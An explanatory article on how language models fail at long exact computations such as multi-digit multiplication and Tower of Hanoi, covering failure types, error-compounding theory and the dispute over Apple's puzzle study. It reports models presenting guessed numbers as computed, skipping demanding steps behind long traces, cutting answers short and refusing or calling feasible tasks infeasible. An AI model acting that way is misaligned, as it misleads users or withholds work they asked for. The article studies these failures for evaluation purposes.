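# How language models fail on long exact computations, and how evaluators can tell the failures apart

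## Long exact computations and the ways an attempt can fail

A long exact computation is a task with many simple, fully determined steps and a result that is either exactly right or wrong. Examples are multiplying two 20-digit numbers and listing the 1,023 moves that solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. An ordinary computer program does either task correctly in a fraction of a second. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are less reliable because they produce the answer as text, piece by piece, and nothing in that process guarantees that each digit or move is correct.

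A language model on a long exact computation may work through the whole task and get one digit wrong. It may also state a number it never worked out, stop partway, decline, or reach its length limit. Sometimes the answer is right but the marking software fails to find it. Evaluators mostly report accuracy, the share of attempts that the software marks as correct, so all of these outcomes count as zero.

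### Tokens, traces, caps and graders

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Models split numbers differently. Llama 3 treats a number of up to three digits as one token, while the Qwen models take each digit separately, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day note in *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors in small models.

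A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes the tokens in the trace as additional to the usual input and output tokens. Some providers hide the trace or show only a summary.

Each run also has an output cap, a limit set by the evaluator or the provider on the number of tokens it may produce. In OpenAI's interface, the cap covers both the reasoning and the final answer, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*. A long reasoning trace can therefore reach the cap before the answer begins.

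Grading is usually automatic. A small program called a parser extracts the answer from the output, and a grader compares it with the correct result. Each study has its own rule for extracting the answer. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) told models to put the number between answer tags and recorded any output without the tags as NULL. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) took the last boxed integer and scored a reply with no answer as wrong. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) took the first integer anywhere in the output.

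### Length and difficulty

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, call long exact computations "tedious". Such computations are not hard in the way that an unsolved problem in mathematics is. The researchers lengthened tasks such as counting words in a paragraph or evaluating a logical formula, and stress that the longer versions require more work of the same kind.

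Multiplication, unlike finding a new proof, can be broken into steps that all come from a fixed list of cases. Mohsenvand's system multiplies by the schoolbook method, and at each step it reads at most three symbols and writes a digit, a carry and the next operation. It takes 56 steps to multiply 74,829 by 6,153, and would take about two million to multiply two 1,000-digit numbers. Every step in either product is one of the same 1,553 cases, because digits and carries combine in a limited number of ways.

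In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give a similar definition of what they call deterministic state tracking. A unique correct state must stay exact through a sequence of operations, so any single deviation is a failure. Summarising a novel is not in this class because many summaries are acceptable.

It also helps to separate planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). In long multiplication the plan is common knowledge, so only the execution remains. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and argue that researchers have mistaken failures of execution on long tasks for an inability to reason. Whether that criticism is fair to a particular study depends on which kinds of failure produced its zero scores.

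Three measures describe how far an attempt got. Per-step accuracy is the probability that a model carries out a step correctly, given a correct state before it. Sinha and colleagues' "step accuracy" is slightly different because it judges each update from whatever state the model had reached, right or wrong. First-error position is the position of the first wrong step, which Guo and colleagues measure as "step-to-first-error". Step coverage is the share of the required steps that an evaluator can find in the trace or the output. Panda and colleagues measured it roughly by counting the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on in each output and comparing the total with the number of steps the procedure required.

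### Seven outputs that score zero

To multiply 74,829 by 6,153 on paper, one multiplies it by 3, by 50, by 100 and by 6,000, and adds the four rows:

224,487 + 3,741,450 + 7,482,900 + 448,974,000 = 460,422,837

The small product here stands in for the longer tasks, and the best current models have no trouble with it. In Mohsenvand's comparison, run on 31 October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right up to 20 digits by 20 digits, and erred only on sums of 300-digit or 1,000-digit numbers. The outputs in the table are constructed examples, and a strict grader would give each one zero.

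| Kind of output | Example |
|---|---|
| Execution slip | Four correct rows, one wrong carry in the addition, "460,322,837" |
| Unsupported answer | "460,518,637", with no rows behind it |
| Curtailed attempt | One correct row, then "about 460 million" |
| Refusal | "This is too long to work out by hand. Please use a calculator." |
| Cut-off | Three correct rows and half of the fourth, then nothing |
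| Missed answer | "460 422 837", read by a parser that stops at the first space |
| Correct report of impossibility | "No sequence of crossings exists", in reply to a puzzle without a solution |

In an **execution slip**, the model does the work but gets at least one step wrong. Here the ten-thousands column adds up to 22, so the model should write 2 and carry 2, but it carries 1. It handles the remaining columns correctly given that carry, and the result is 100,000 too low. Nearly every step is right, so "cannot multiply" would be a poor description of this run. An evaluator can confirm this and find the error by recomputing each line from the one before it.

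*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) includes a trace from a very small model working on 983 × 43. The model got all six partial products right but added them up to 43,992 instead of 42,269. Models from the same project scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication under strict grading, although the traces showed correct single-digit products and the right number of zeros. Carries are also a known weak point. For *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers read through the multiplication errors of two small models by hand. Their list of typical errors includes a column that sums to 9 where it should sum to 10, or the reverse.

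The 983 × 43 trace also shows why evaluators have to fix the size of a step before they classify a failure. Its format required the model to add as many as nine numbers in a single line. If that line counts as one step, the error looks like a slip, but if each column counts as a step, the model wrote out none of the column sums and the total looks like an answer without work behind it.

An **unsupported answer** is a definite answer given as if computed, when the model did not carry out the steps needed to reach it. The number 460,518,637 has the correct first three and last two digits, which take little work to find. Rounding the problem to 74,800 × 6,150 gives 460,020,000, which starts with the same three digits, and the last two digits depend only on 29 × 53 = 1,537. The four digits in between are wrong, and finding them requires the rest of the multiplication. *Language Models are Symbolic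 Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) explains a similar pattern in the same way. In 48 × 39 = 1,872, the final 2 follows from 8 × 9 alone, while the 7 beside it depends on two more products and a carry, so models learn the outer digits first. The pattern is not universal. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), two Llama 2 models predicted the first digit of 592 × 392 correctly and missed the last.

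Bolton and colleagues allowed their models only ten new tokens per problem, which left no room to write out steps. Qwen3.5-2B still got 56.4% of 16,991 multiplication problems right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. So a model can be right without showing steps, and when it is wrong, its answer can still look plausible.

A score of zero for 460,518,637 doesn't show whether the model attempted the multiplication and failed or never attempted it. The size of the error doesn't settle this either, since this answer is off by 95,800, which is less than the error from the slip above. Step coverage is more useful, because a trace with none of the four rows is strong evidence that the model skipped the work. It isn't proof, since a network can do some arithmetic internally without writing it down. A model can also skip work and still write a long trace. According to *SoS1* (2025),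 some reasoning models wrote out the easy stages of a test on polynomials, skipped the computationally demanding one and guessed the result from what they already had.

A **curtailed attempt** is one that the model ends early without being cut off, often with "the pattern continues" or an estimate labelled as one. An estimate such as "about 460 million" can be true and still score zero under an exact-match rule, the same as a wild guess. The evaluator may then infer that the model had reached its limit. But the run ended normally, far below the cap, and every written step is correct, which counts against that inference. Only another run with different instructions can settle whether the model could have finished.

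In a **refusal**, the model says that it will not or cannot do the computation and gives no answer. *LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark of long written outputs, separates refusal from curtailment by the amount of relevant content. It uses "direct refusal" when there is almost none and "refusal with attempt" when the model does part of the work. A model that writes "I cannot multiply numbers this long" may still get the product right when told to answer anyway, so an evaluator can't conclude from the statement alone that the model lacks the ability.

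Abstention, a narrower idea, means declining to answer because the model's estimated chance of being wrong is too high. Good abstention depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A model that gives 70% confidence for each of 100 products is well calibrated if about 70 are correct.

A **cut-off** is a run that the output cap ends before the answer is complete. It provides little evidence about ability, and it can look like a refusal. In a February 2026 post titled *Responses API*, a developer reported runs on OpenAI's interface that used up their tokens on reasoning and returned no visible text. The status record that comes with the output gives the cause. A higher cap would not necessarily have allowed the run to finish. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) examined futile reasoning, in which models work on problems beyond their ability,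 and found that in 30–40% of the cases the model kept starting new attempts without end. Such a run will hit any cap. The evaluator has to check whether the steps before the cut were correct and still advancing.

A **missed answer** is a correct answer that the parser or grader failed to find or accept. A parser that stops at a space reads "460 422 837" as 460. Grover's first-integer rule works for a bare number, but it would pick up a number from the question if the output restated the problem before answering it. In such cases the conclusion that the model cannot compute is false, and reading the raw output is enough to show it. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) had to extend its parser during the main run to accept integers with grouped digits.

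The last row of the table needs an example other than multiplication, because every multiplication has an answer. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that with a three-person boat, the puzzle is solvable only for up to five pairs, and that an earlier study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), had set larger versions and counted the models' attempts as failures. A grader that accepts only a list of moves gives zero to a model that correctly reports that the puzzle is impossible. Evaluators could identify unsolvable puzzles before scoring with a proof or an exhaustive search.

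Evaluators also need that check for the opposite reason. On travel-planning problems, Malek and colleagues saw models sample a few itineraries and then declare the task infeasible. However, *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that most reasoning models noticed early that a question might be unsolvable but rarely abstained.

### Why the kind of failure matters

Someone who copies 460,518,637 into a spreadsheet has no warning that anything is wrong. An execution slip can mislead in the same way, though a careful reader can check the working if it is visible. After a refusal or an estimate labelled as one, the user knows they don't have the exact answer. A missed answer doesn't harm the user, because the error is the evaluator's.

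Mohsenvand's comparison shows that an accuracy score can conceal how a model fails. On products of two 20-digit numbers, with one run per problem, GLM-5.3 got 2 of 20 right and Gemma 4 31B got 5 of 20. All 18 of GLM-5.3's failures ran into the cap of 32,768 tokens, while all 15 of Gemma's were finished replies with a wrong number. Gemma was therefore more accurate, but it gave 15 false products and GLM-5.3 gave none. The counts do not show how many of Gemma's wrong numbers were slips in a calculation and how many were given without one. The seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, all on long sums, were also finished replies, well within the cap.

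### Runs with more than one failure

A single attempt can fall into more than one category. A model may drop a carry in the second row, start again because its totals disagree, lose its place and finish with 460,518,637. That run contains a slip and ends in an unsupported answer. Another run may drop the same carry and then hit the token cap. With more tokens, it would have completed a wrong answer unless it went back and found the error.

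When a run fails in several ways, a fixed order of priority can decide which failure to count. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a system that sorts its own failures by rule. It checks first for a violation of the answer format, then for a missing answer, then for a mismatch between the derivation and the answer, and only then for an arithmetic error. The stated aim is to assign the earliest cause, but a long computation with a wrong carry in row two that later hits the cap counts as a missing answer, and the tally omits the carry error. The scheme also labels a missing answer "abstention", even when the budget ran out. Evaluators can avoid losing earlier errors by recording every failure in a run and the step at which it occurred.

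Some failures are hard to classify. *PetriBench* (2026) has a separate category for runs in which the reasoning supports the right conclusion but the model reports a different one. For example, a model might reach 460,422,837 in its trace but write 460,422,387 on the final line. Under the definitions used here, that is an execution slip, because copying the result is the last step of the work.

Automatic sorting also identifies some kinds of failure much more reliably than others. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a rule-based diagnosis on the traces of a training set with 1,068 failures. The diagnosis recognised 98.9% of truncated runs and 62.8% of runs in which the model never computed a needed intermediate value, but only 42.5% of plain computation errors.

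## What theory predicts about errors and shortcuts in long computations

The execution slip is the easiest to describe mathematically of all the failures that score zero. Suppose a model has a per-step accuracy of p, and the task has T steps, all of which must be correct. The chance of completing the task is p^T. With p = 0.999, or one slip in a thousand steps, a model would get through the 56 steps of 74,829 × 6,153 about 95% of the time. It would list the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly only 36% of the time.

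To find the length at which success falls to one half, set p^T equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

T = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Replacing 0.5 by 0.9 gives the length that a model can manage nine times out of ten, which is much shorter.

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Success on 1,023 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 36% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 90% |

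When per-step accuracy is close to 1, the half-success length, which is the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without an error, is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point, but it removes nine errors out of ten and makes the length about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues use this relationship to argue that slow gains on short tests can hide fast gains on long tasks. For example, when per-step accuracy rises from 0.99 to 0.995 and then to 0.9975, the shrinking gains make progress appear to be running out, but the half-success length doubles each time, from 69 to 138 to 277 steps.

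The formula can also be used to estimate an error rate from a score. In Mohsenvand's comparison, three frontier models each computed all 20 of the longest products correctly. The schoolbook method needs roughly 800 steps per product, or 16,000 in total. To have an even chance of getting all 20 right, a model must average no more than about one error in 23,000 steps. This figure assumes the schoolbook method and counts only errors that remain in the answer, so a model that often makes errors but corrects them would get the same score.

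Whether T counts steps or tokens also matters. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) gives an example with 10,000 tokens, where a per-token accuracy of 0.9999 yields a success rate just under 37%. At the paper's estimate of ten tokens per Hanoi move, 10,000 tokens is about the length of the ten-disk solution, and an accuracy of 0.9999 per token is about 0.999 per move.

### Where the argument comes from

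In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) combined a proof of this kind with experiments on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. At the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got only 55% and 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The trained model was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps.

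They then checked each step the models wrote. A local error is a wrong result from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct operation on inputs that were already wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, as one would expect if a single error makes every result that depends on it wrong. Current models are far better at multiplication, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

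In slides for a talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun (2024) extended the argument to everything a language model writes. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and cited *Faith and Fate*. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself, LeCun conceded that this is a strong assumption (recalled in Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

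### Hard steps, mixed runs and repairs

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra and lists the three assumptions it rests on: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Each assumption can fail, with different consequences.

If accuracy varies from step to step, the chance of success is the product of the separate accuracies, so one bad step can greatly reduce it. For example, if 194 steps have an accuracy of 0.9999 and one has an accuracy of 0.3, the average is 0.9963. Using that average for all 195 steps gives a 49% chance of success, but the actual chance is 29%. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this pattern in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces change places by slides and jumps. They gave the models the solution strategy and asked for each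 move in a separate call. The models made almost no errors on most moves. From n = 12 upwards, however, OpenAI's o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time, and majority voting didn't help because it kept making the same mistake. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so studying the puzzle alone isn't enough to identify the hard steps.

The formula requires each step to succeed with probability p when every earlier step was right, which is a weaker condition than full independence between steps. Sinha and colleagues found that some models err more often once their context contains errors, but this doesn't affect the formula, because a run without repairs has already failed at its first error. Differences between runs are a bigger problem. Suppose half of the runs have a per-step accuracy of 0.999 and the other half 0.99, perhaps because some inputs contain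 more carries. At 693 steps, 25% of all runs succeed, whereas the average accuracy of 0.9945 would predict 2%. The less accurate runs tend to fail early, so the error rate among the remaining runs falls as the computation goes on, even though no individual run becomes more accurate.

Repairs change the result most. Dziri and colleagues already had a term for them. Let ε be the chance that a step turns a correct state into a wrong one, and c the chance that it turns a wrong state into a correct one. If s(n) is the probability of being right after n steps, then

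s(n) = (1 − ε) · s(n−1) + c · (1 − s(n−1))

As n grows, s(n) approaches c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues give this value as an upper bound, because they take c to be the largest possible chance of recovery. With no repairs the limit is zero, as before. With ε = 0.001, a repair chance of 0.001 per step gives a limit of 50%, and a repair chance of 0.01 gives 91%. So the dispute about whether errors doom long computations is largely about c. Dziri and colleagues took c to be much smaller than ε, because in their proof a wrong state becomes right only by luck. That assumption is reasonable for a model that never checks its earlier work, but much less so for a reasoning model that recomputes a row and compares the results.

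LeCun's formula still holds in a narrow sense despite this objection. A wrong carry that the model can still fix has not taken the text outside the set of correct answers, so it doesn't count towards e. But this means that e is not the rate of slips in the trace, and an evaluator who uses that rate in the formula will predict too many failures. Whether a slip can be fixed also depends on the form of the answer. In multiplication only the last number counts, so the model can correct earlier slips, but when a grader checks a list of Hanoi moves one by one, the model can't repair a wrong move once it is in the final list.

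Miranda proposes fitting both models to curves of success against length, to see whether real systems with a verifier (a program that checks each step) behave as if errors were permanent. The post reports no such data, but Pushkin and Abbé have evidence that repairs happen. When they let o4-mini write eight moves ahead, it did better on the hardest moves but slightly worse on the easy ones. By combining these overlapping forecasts, they got it to solve the puzzle up to n = 13, while the version with fully separate calls failed beyond n = 11.

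Lawsen raises a different objection to the compounding argument, that it assumes models can't recognise their own limits and adapt. Lawsen cites a model that stopped a Tower of Hanoi solution early to avoid making it too long. This is a good reason not to count the run as a slip, but it doesn't justify expecting a higher success rate, because a model that stops early still doesn't produce the full list of moves.

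### How much work fits into one token

A separate line of theory concerns answers produced without enough computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that send their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer can use only what the layer below has computed, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations the network can perform in sequence for each token. A longer input gives the network more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

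Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass through a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. The limit comes from the same parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at scale.

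Two toy problems show where a circuit's fixed depth matters. In the first, a coin is flipped or left alone according to a list of a thousand instructions. The final side depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and a fixed-depth circuit can count the flips all at once. In the second, five cups are rearranged a thousand times. The order of the rearrangements matters, and no known fixed-depth circuit can compute the final arrangement. Complexity theorists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

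Written steps get around the limit because the model reads back each token it writes and makes another pass through its layers. Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length itself adds real power on sequential problems. These results concern what a transformer could do with suitable weights, which training may not find.

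He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, proved that if one replaces an existing model's trace with filler or a restatement of the question, its accuracy can't exceed the task's "ceiling", the best score that any circuit of fixed depth could reach. For a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements, the ceiling on long inputs is one in 60, the same as guessing. Experiments with small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements were consistent with this. Models trained to write out each intermediate arrangement solved every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the trace. Models trained without a trace solved only short lists, though those with more layers solved longer ones. Among models trained to write a fixed number of steps, only those that wrote one step per rearrangement solved the task.

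So if a model writes only a ten-token trace before giving the final position of the cups after a thousand rearrangements, it almost certainly recalled the answer, found a shortcut or guessed rather than tracking the cups. A short trace on a serial task like this is therefore strong evidence that the answer is unsupported, even if it is correct.

The inference has limits. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, but they don't give the input length at which a particular many-layered model has too few layers for the computation. A task can also need many sequential steps in its worst cases while a shallow method handles nearly all typical inputs, which would explain high accuracy without a trace. Finally, the theory doesn't require a trace to be readable. A long trace without recognisable steps could still carry the computation in another form, so low step coverage is weaker evidence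 than a trace that is too short.

Multiplication is a bigger exception, because it isn't inherently serial. The schoolbook method passes carries from column to column, but a circuit can compute all the digit products at once and work out the carries in parallel. Multiplication is in TC⁰. Even the Tower of Hanoi has a parallel solution, since one can compute the 700th move directly from the number 700. The model still has to write all 1,023 moves, but it needn't derive each from the last. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can express solutions to all their tasks. A correct product with no visible working could therefore come from a genuine computation inside the network or from a shortcut, and we can't tell which from theory alone.

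Written steps don't reliably show how a model reached its answer. Dziri and colleagues examined correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size absent from the training set, and found at least one error in the written steps for 82.3% of them. The model must have reached those answers at least partly by some other route.

### What a finite test can certify

A model has to write many steps to complete a serial task, and it can make an error at each one. Testing can rule out errors in computations of every length only if what the model reads at each step is strictly limited. Mohsenvand's Sketchpad system is designed to meet this condition. The model sees at most three symbols at a time and none of the earlier steps, while an ordinary program keeps the sheet of digits.

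Across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the model can receive only 2,446 views. Mohsenvand proves by induction that if it handles every one of them correctly, it is exact on inputs of any length. If the sheet is correct before a step, the model receives one of the views it has passed, so the sheet is also correct after the step. In the compounding formula, p is exactly 1, so p^T is 1 for any T. The model passed all 2,446 views on a laptop. The correct output always scored at least 3.02 above the next-highest output on the model's internal scale, so numerical noise below half that margin can't change a result. The guarantee covers only the model's part. The theorem assumes that the surrounding program lays out the digits properly and never presents an unlisted view, which Mohsenvand checks by other means.

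Ordinary reasoning traces don't meet the condition, because each new token can depend on everything before it. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is enough for such traces. The proof constructs a model that should keep copying the same symbol. One component adds a little to the score of the wrong symbol, and the amount grows with the length of the context. The builder can tune that component so that it doesn't change the output on any test. If the longest test has 100 tokens, which is room for 46 steps, the construction gives a model that is right through step 151 and wrong after that.

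Nobody has shown that real models contain such a component. Checking the individual steps is enough if the earlier text always shifts each score by less than half the correct answer's lead. But that has to hold at every length, and testing up to some length can't establish it. A perfect record on 300-digit sums is good evidence about other sums of that length, but using p^T to extend that result to 1,000 digits assumes that p stays the same, which the tests don't show.

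### Predictions to test

If slips are the only source of error, each step is correct with the same probability p, and no errors are repaired, first errors should occur at a constant rate among the runs that are still correct. The raw count of first errors should fall over time because fewer correct runs remain. With p = 0.999 and 1,000 runs, about 95 runs should make their first error within the first 100 steps. About 368 should still be correct after step 1,000, and about 35 of those should fail in the next 100 steps. The rate is about 9.5% per 100 steps in both cases.

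The total length of the task shouldn't matter either, so a model should be as reliable over the first hundred steps of a 2,000-step task as over the first hundred of a 200-step task. A cluster of first errors at one position points to a hard step. A falling error rate suggests a mixture of easy and difficult runs, and a rising one suggests that the growing context is causing errors. If the model makes errors at the start of long tasks but not short ones, it is probably approaching the long tasks differently.

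The theory does not predict that a model will write less as the task grows. The compounding formula describes steps that the model attempts, and a model that slips at move 400 of the ten-disk puzzle should still write about 1,023 moves in total, many of them wrong. The results on serial work imply that longer tasks need longer traces, but not that a model will write them. If the number of written steps levels off or shrinks as the task gets longer, slips can't fully explain the failure.

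## The puzzle experiments and the dispute over accuracy collapse

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and five colleagues at Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero on four puzzles once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning traces. One would not expect this pattern from slips alone. Critics replied that the zeros came from token limits, from models that stopped early to save space, and from puzzles with no solution. The researchers revised the paper in November 2025, and it appeared in the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

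### How the experiment worked

The four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks by moving one top block at a time. Increasing a puzzle's size lengthens its solution. Each extra disk roughly doubles the Hanoi solution, from 127 moves with seven disks to 255 with eight. Checkers Jumping takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n pieces on each side, or 24 moves for n = 4. River Crossing takes 11 trips with three pairs.

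The researchers mainly compared models with and without a reasoning trace. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) in both modes and compared DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), which answers directly. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) but couldn't read its traces.

Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with at most 64,000 tokens per attempt. The prompt specified a list of moves, each giving the disk, its starting peg and its destination peg. A program searched the output for this list, and a simulator then played the moves in order. In Hanoi, the simulator rejected moves from an empty peg, moves of a disk that was not on top, and moves that put a larger disk on a smaller one. It accepted any legal route to the goal, however long.

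### Accuracy and trace length

On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk runs, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus estimates from the paper's charts that Claude scored less than 80% with seven disks and almost zero with eight.

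The reasoning traces at first grew longer as the puzzles got larger. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, they began to shrink, although most runs were far below the length cap. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. The researchers took this decline as a sign of a basic limit on how models scale their reasoning.

Token counts can't show why the traces became shorter. The researchers counted only the tokens of the trace, so the count would drop the same way whether a model gave up or planned less but still wrote a full list in its answer. Lawsen notes that on large Hanoi puzzles, models skipped the intermediate states and went straight to the final list. The number of moves in that list would tell the two cases apart, but the paper reports only where the first failure occurred.

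### What the format filter may have removed

Before the analysis, the researchers removed runs that did not follow the requested format, but they don't report how many. This filter would remove refusals, which contain no list of moves, and it could also remove attempts that ended with "the pattern continues". If so, the published results leave out some of the runs that critics thought explained the collapse.

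The number of scored runs seems to have varied. With 25 runs, accuracy can only be a multiple of 4%, but DeepSeek-R1 has a score of 18.2%, which would fit 4 successes in 22 runs. Its score of 44.1% on a Blocks World puzzle with four blocks doesn't match any number of successes in 25 or fewer runs.

Some attempts that the model cut short may also have passed the filter. The extraction program deleted comments, meaning any text after a # sign, from the list of moves. If a model wrote 60 legal moves and then "# and so on", the program would keep only the 60 moves, and the simulator would fail the list for not reaching the goal. The researchers recorded the type of each failure but published no totals, so readers can't tell how many lists contained an illegal move and how many ended too soon.

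*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) treats format errors in the opposite way. Its Hanoi checker fails a run at the first move that doesn't have exactly three parts. If a model stops with a remark in place of a move, the study counts this as a reasoning failure, while Apple's filter might have dropped the remark. Prompts can also make format errors harder to tell from reasoning failures. The Hanoi prompt in *Lost in Context* (2026), a study of how models behave with long contexts, contains an instruction to write nothing but the moves, followed by an instruction to include a section of reasoning.

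### Token limits and early stopping

Lawsen's comment, dated 10 June 2025, argued that the models understood the puzzles but decided not to write out thousands of moves. Its main evidence was an output that a user of the social network X got when repeating the Hanoi test: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A single output doesn't show how often models cut their answers short in this way, or at what puzzle sizes.

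The comment also checked whether the answers could fit within the cap. At ten tokens per move, the final list alone comes to these totals:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a 64,000-token cap, a 12-disk answer fits and leaves about 23,000 tokens for the trace. A 13-disk answer does not fit, so evaluators can't learn anything about the model from a score of zero at that size. Apple's revision dropped all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

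The first version of the comment made a stronger claim, that the cap would stop models at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. It assumed that models write out the complete list of moves again at every step, so that the token count grows with the square of the number of moves and seven disks take about 81,000 tokens. Readers pointed out that models don't write this way, and Lawsen corrected the calculation and now concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks. That is well before the cap, since an eight-disk list takes up only 4% of it. Lawsen suggests instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. That would explain attempts that were cut short, but not lists that contain illegal moves.

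### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and Google's Gemini 2.5 (2025) wrote one with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models could state the recursive method, which appears in many textbooks, but not that they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves.

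Apple had also tested this distinction by adding the solution method to the prompt. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus that all the model had to do was follow the steps. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For Hanoi, the results of the two tests are consistent. The models already had the method, so supplying it could not help much, and the failure must come from executing it incorrectly or from a decision not to complete it.

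The same test on Checkers Jumping is harder to interpret. The method Apple supplied there tries moves and backtracks until some sequence works, so a model that follows it still has to explore dead ends rather than just execute a known list of steps. The strategy Pushkin and Abbé supplied makes a cleaner test because it determines each move. Apple's lists contain only moves, but Pushkin and Abbé also ask for the new state after each move, which lets them distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the board.

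### Where the first errors came

In the revised paper, Apple answers the argument about token limits mainly by pointing to where the first error occurs. With eight disks, it came at about move 40 of 255 according to the reply to critics, or about move 50 according to a later passage in the appendix. With ten disks, it typically came within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves. A list uses about 400 tokens to reach move 40, so the token limit can't have caused an error there.

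These positions also allow a rough test of whether per-step accuracy, p, was constant. If half of all runs are still correct after move 40, then p^40 = 0.5 and p is about 0.983. A median first error at move 100 gives p = 0.993. The paper also reports that Claude failed before move 50 at 12 disks, although it got through more than 100 moves at ten. A median first error at move 50 would give p = 0.986. So the implied accuracy rises between eight and ten disks and falls at 12.

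The comparison is rough because the reported positions are approximate and the paper doesn't present them as medians. If they were medians of 25 runs, chance would typically shift each one by about 30%, and a gap as wide as the one between 40 and 100 would be unlikely if p were the same for both.

A hard move somewhere in the sequence can't explain the pattern either. To move ten disks to the third peg, the shortest solution first moves nine to the middle peg, which requires first moving eight to the third peg. The ten-disk solution therefore begins with the complete eight-disk solution, and the 12-disk solution begins with the complete ten-disk one, so the first 255 moves are the same at all three sizes. If Claude was following the shortest solution, it failed at 12 disks on moves it had got right at ten. The remaining explanations are chance or some difference in how the model approached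 the larger puzzle.

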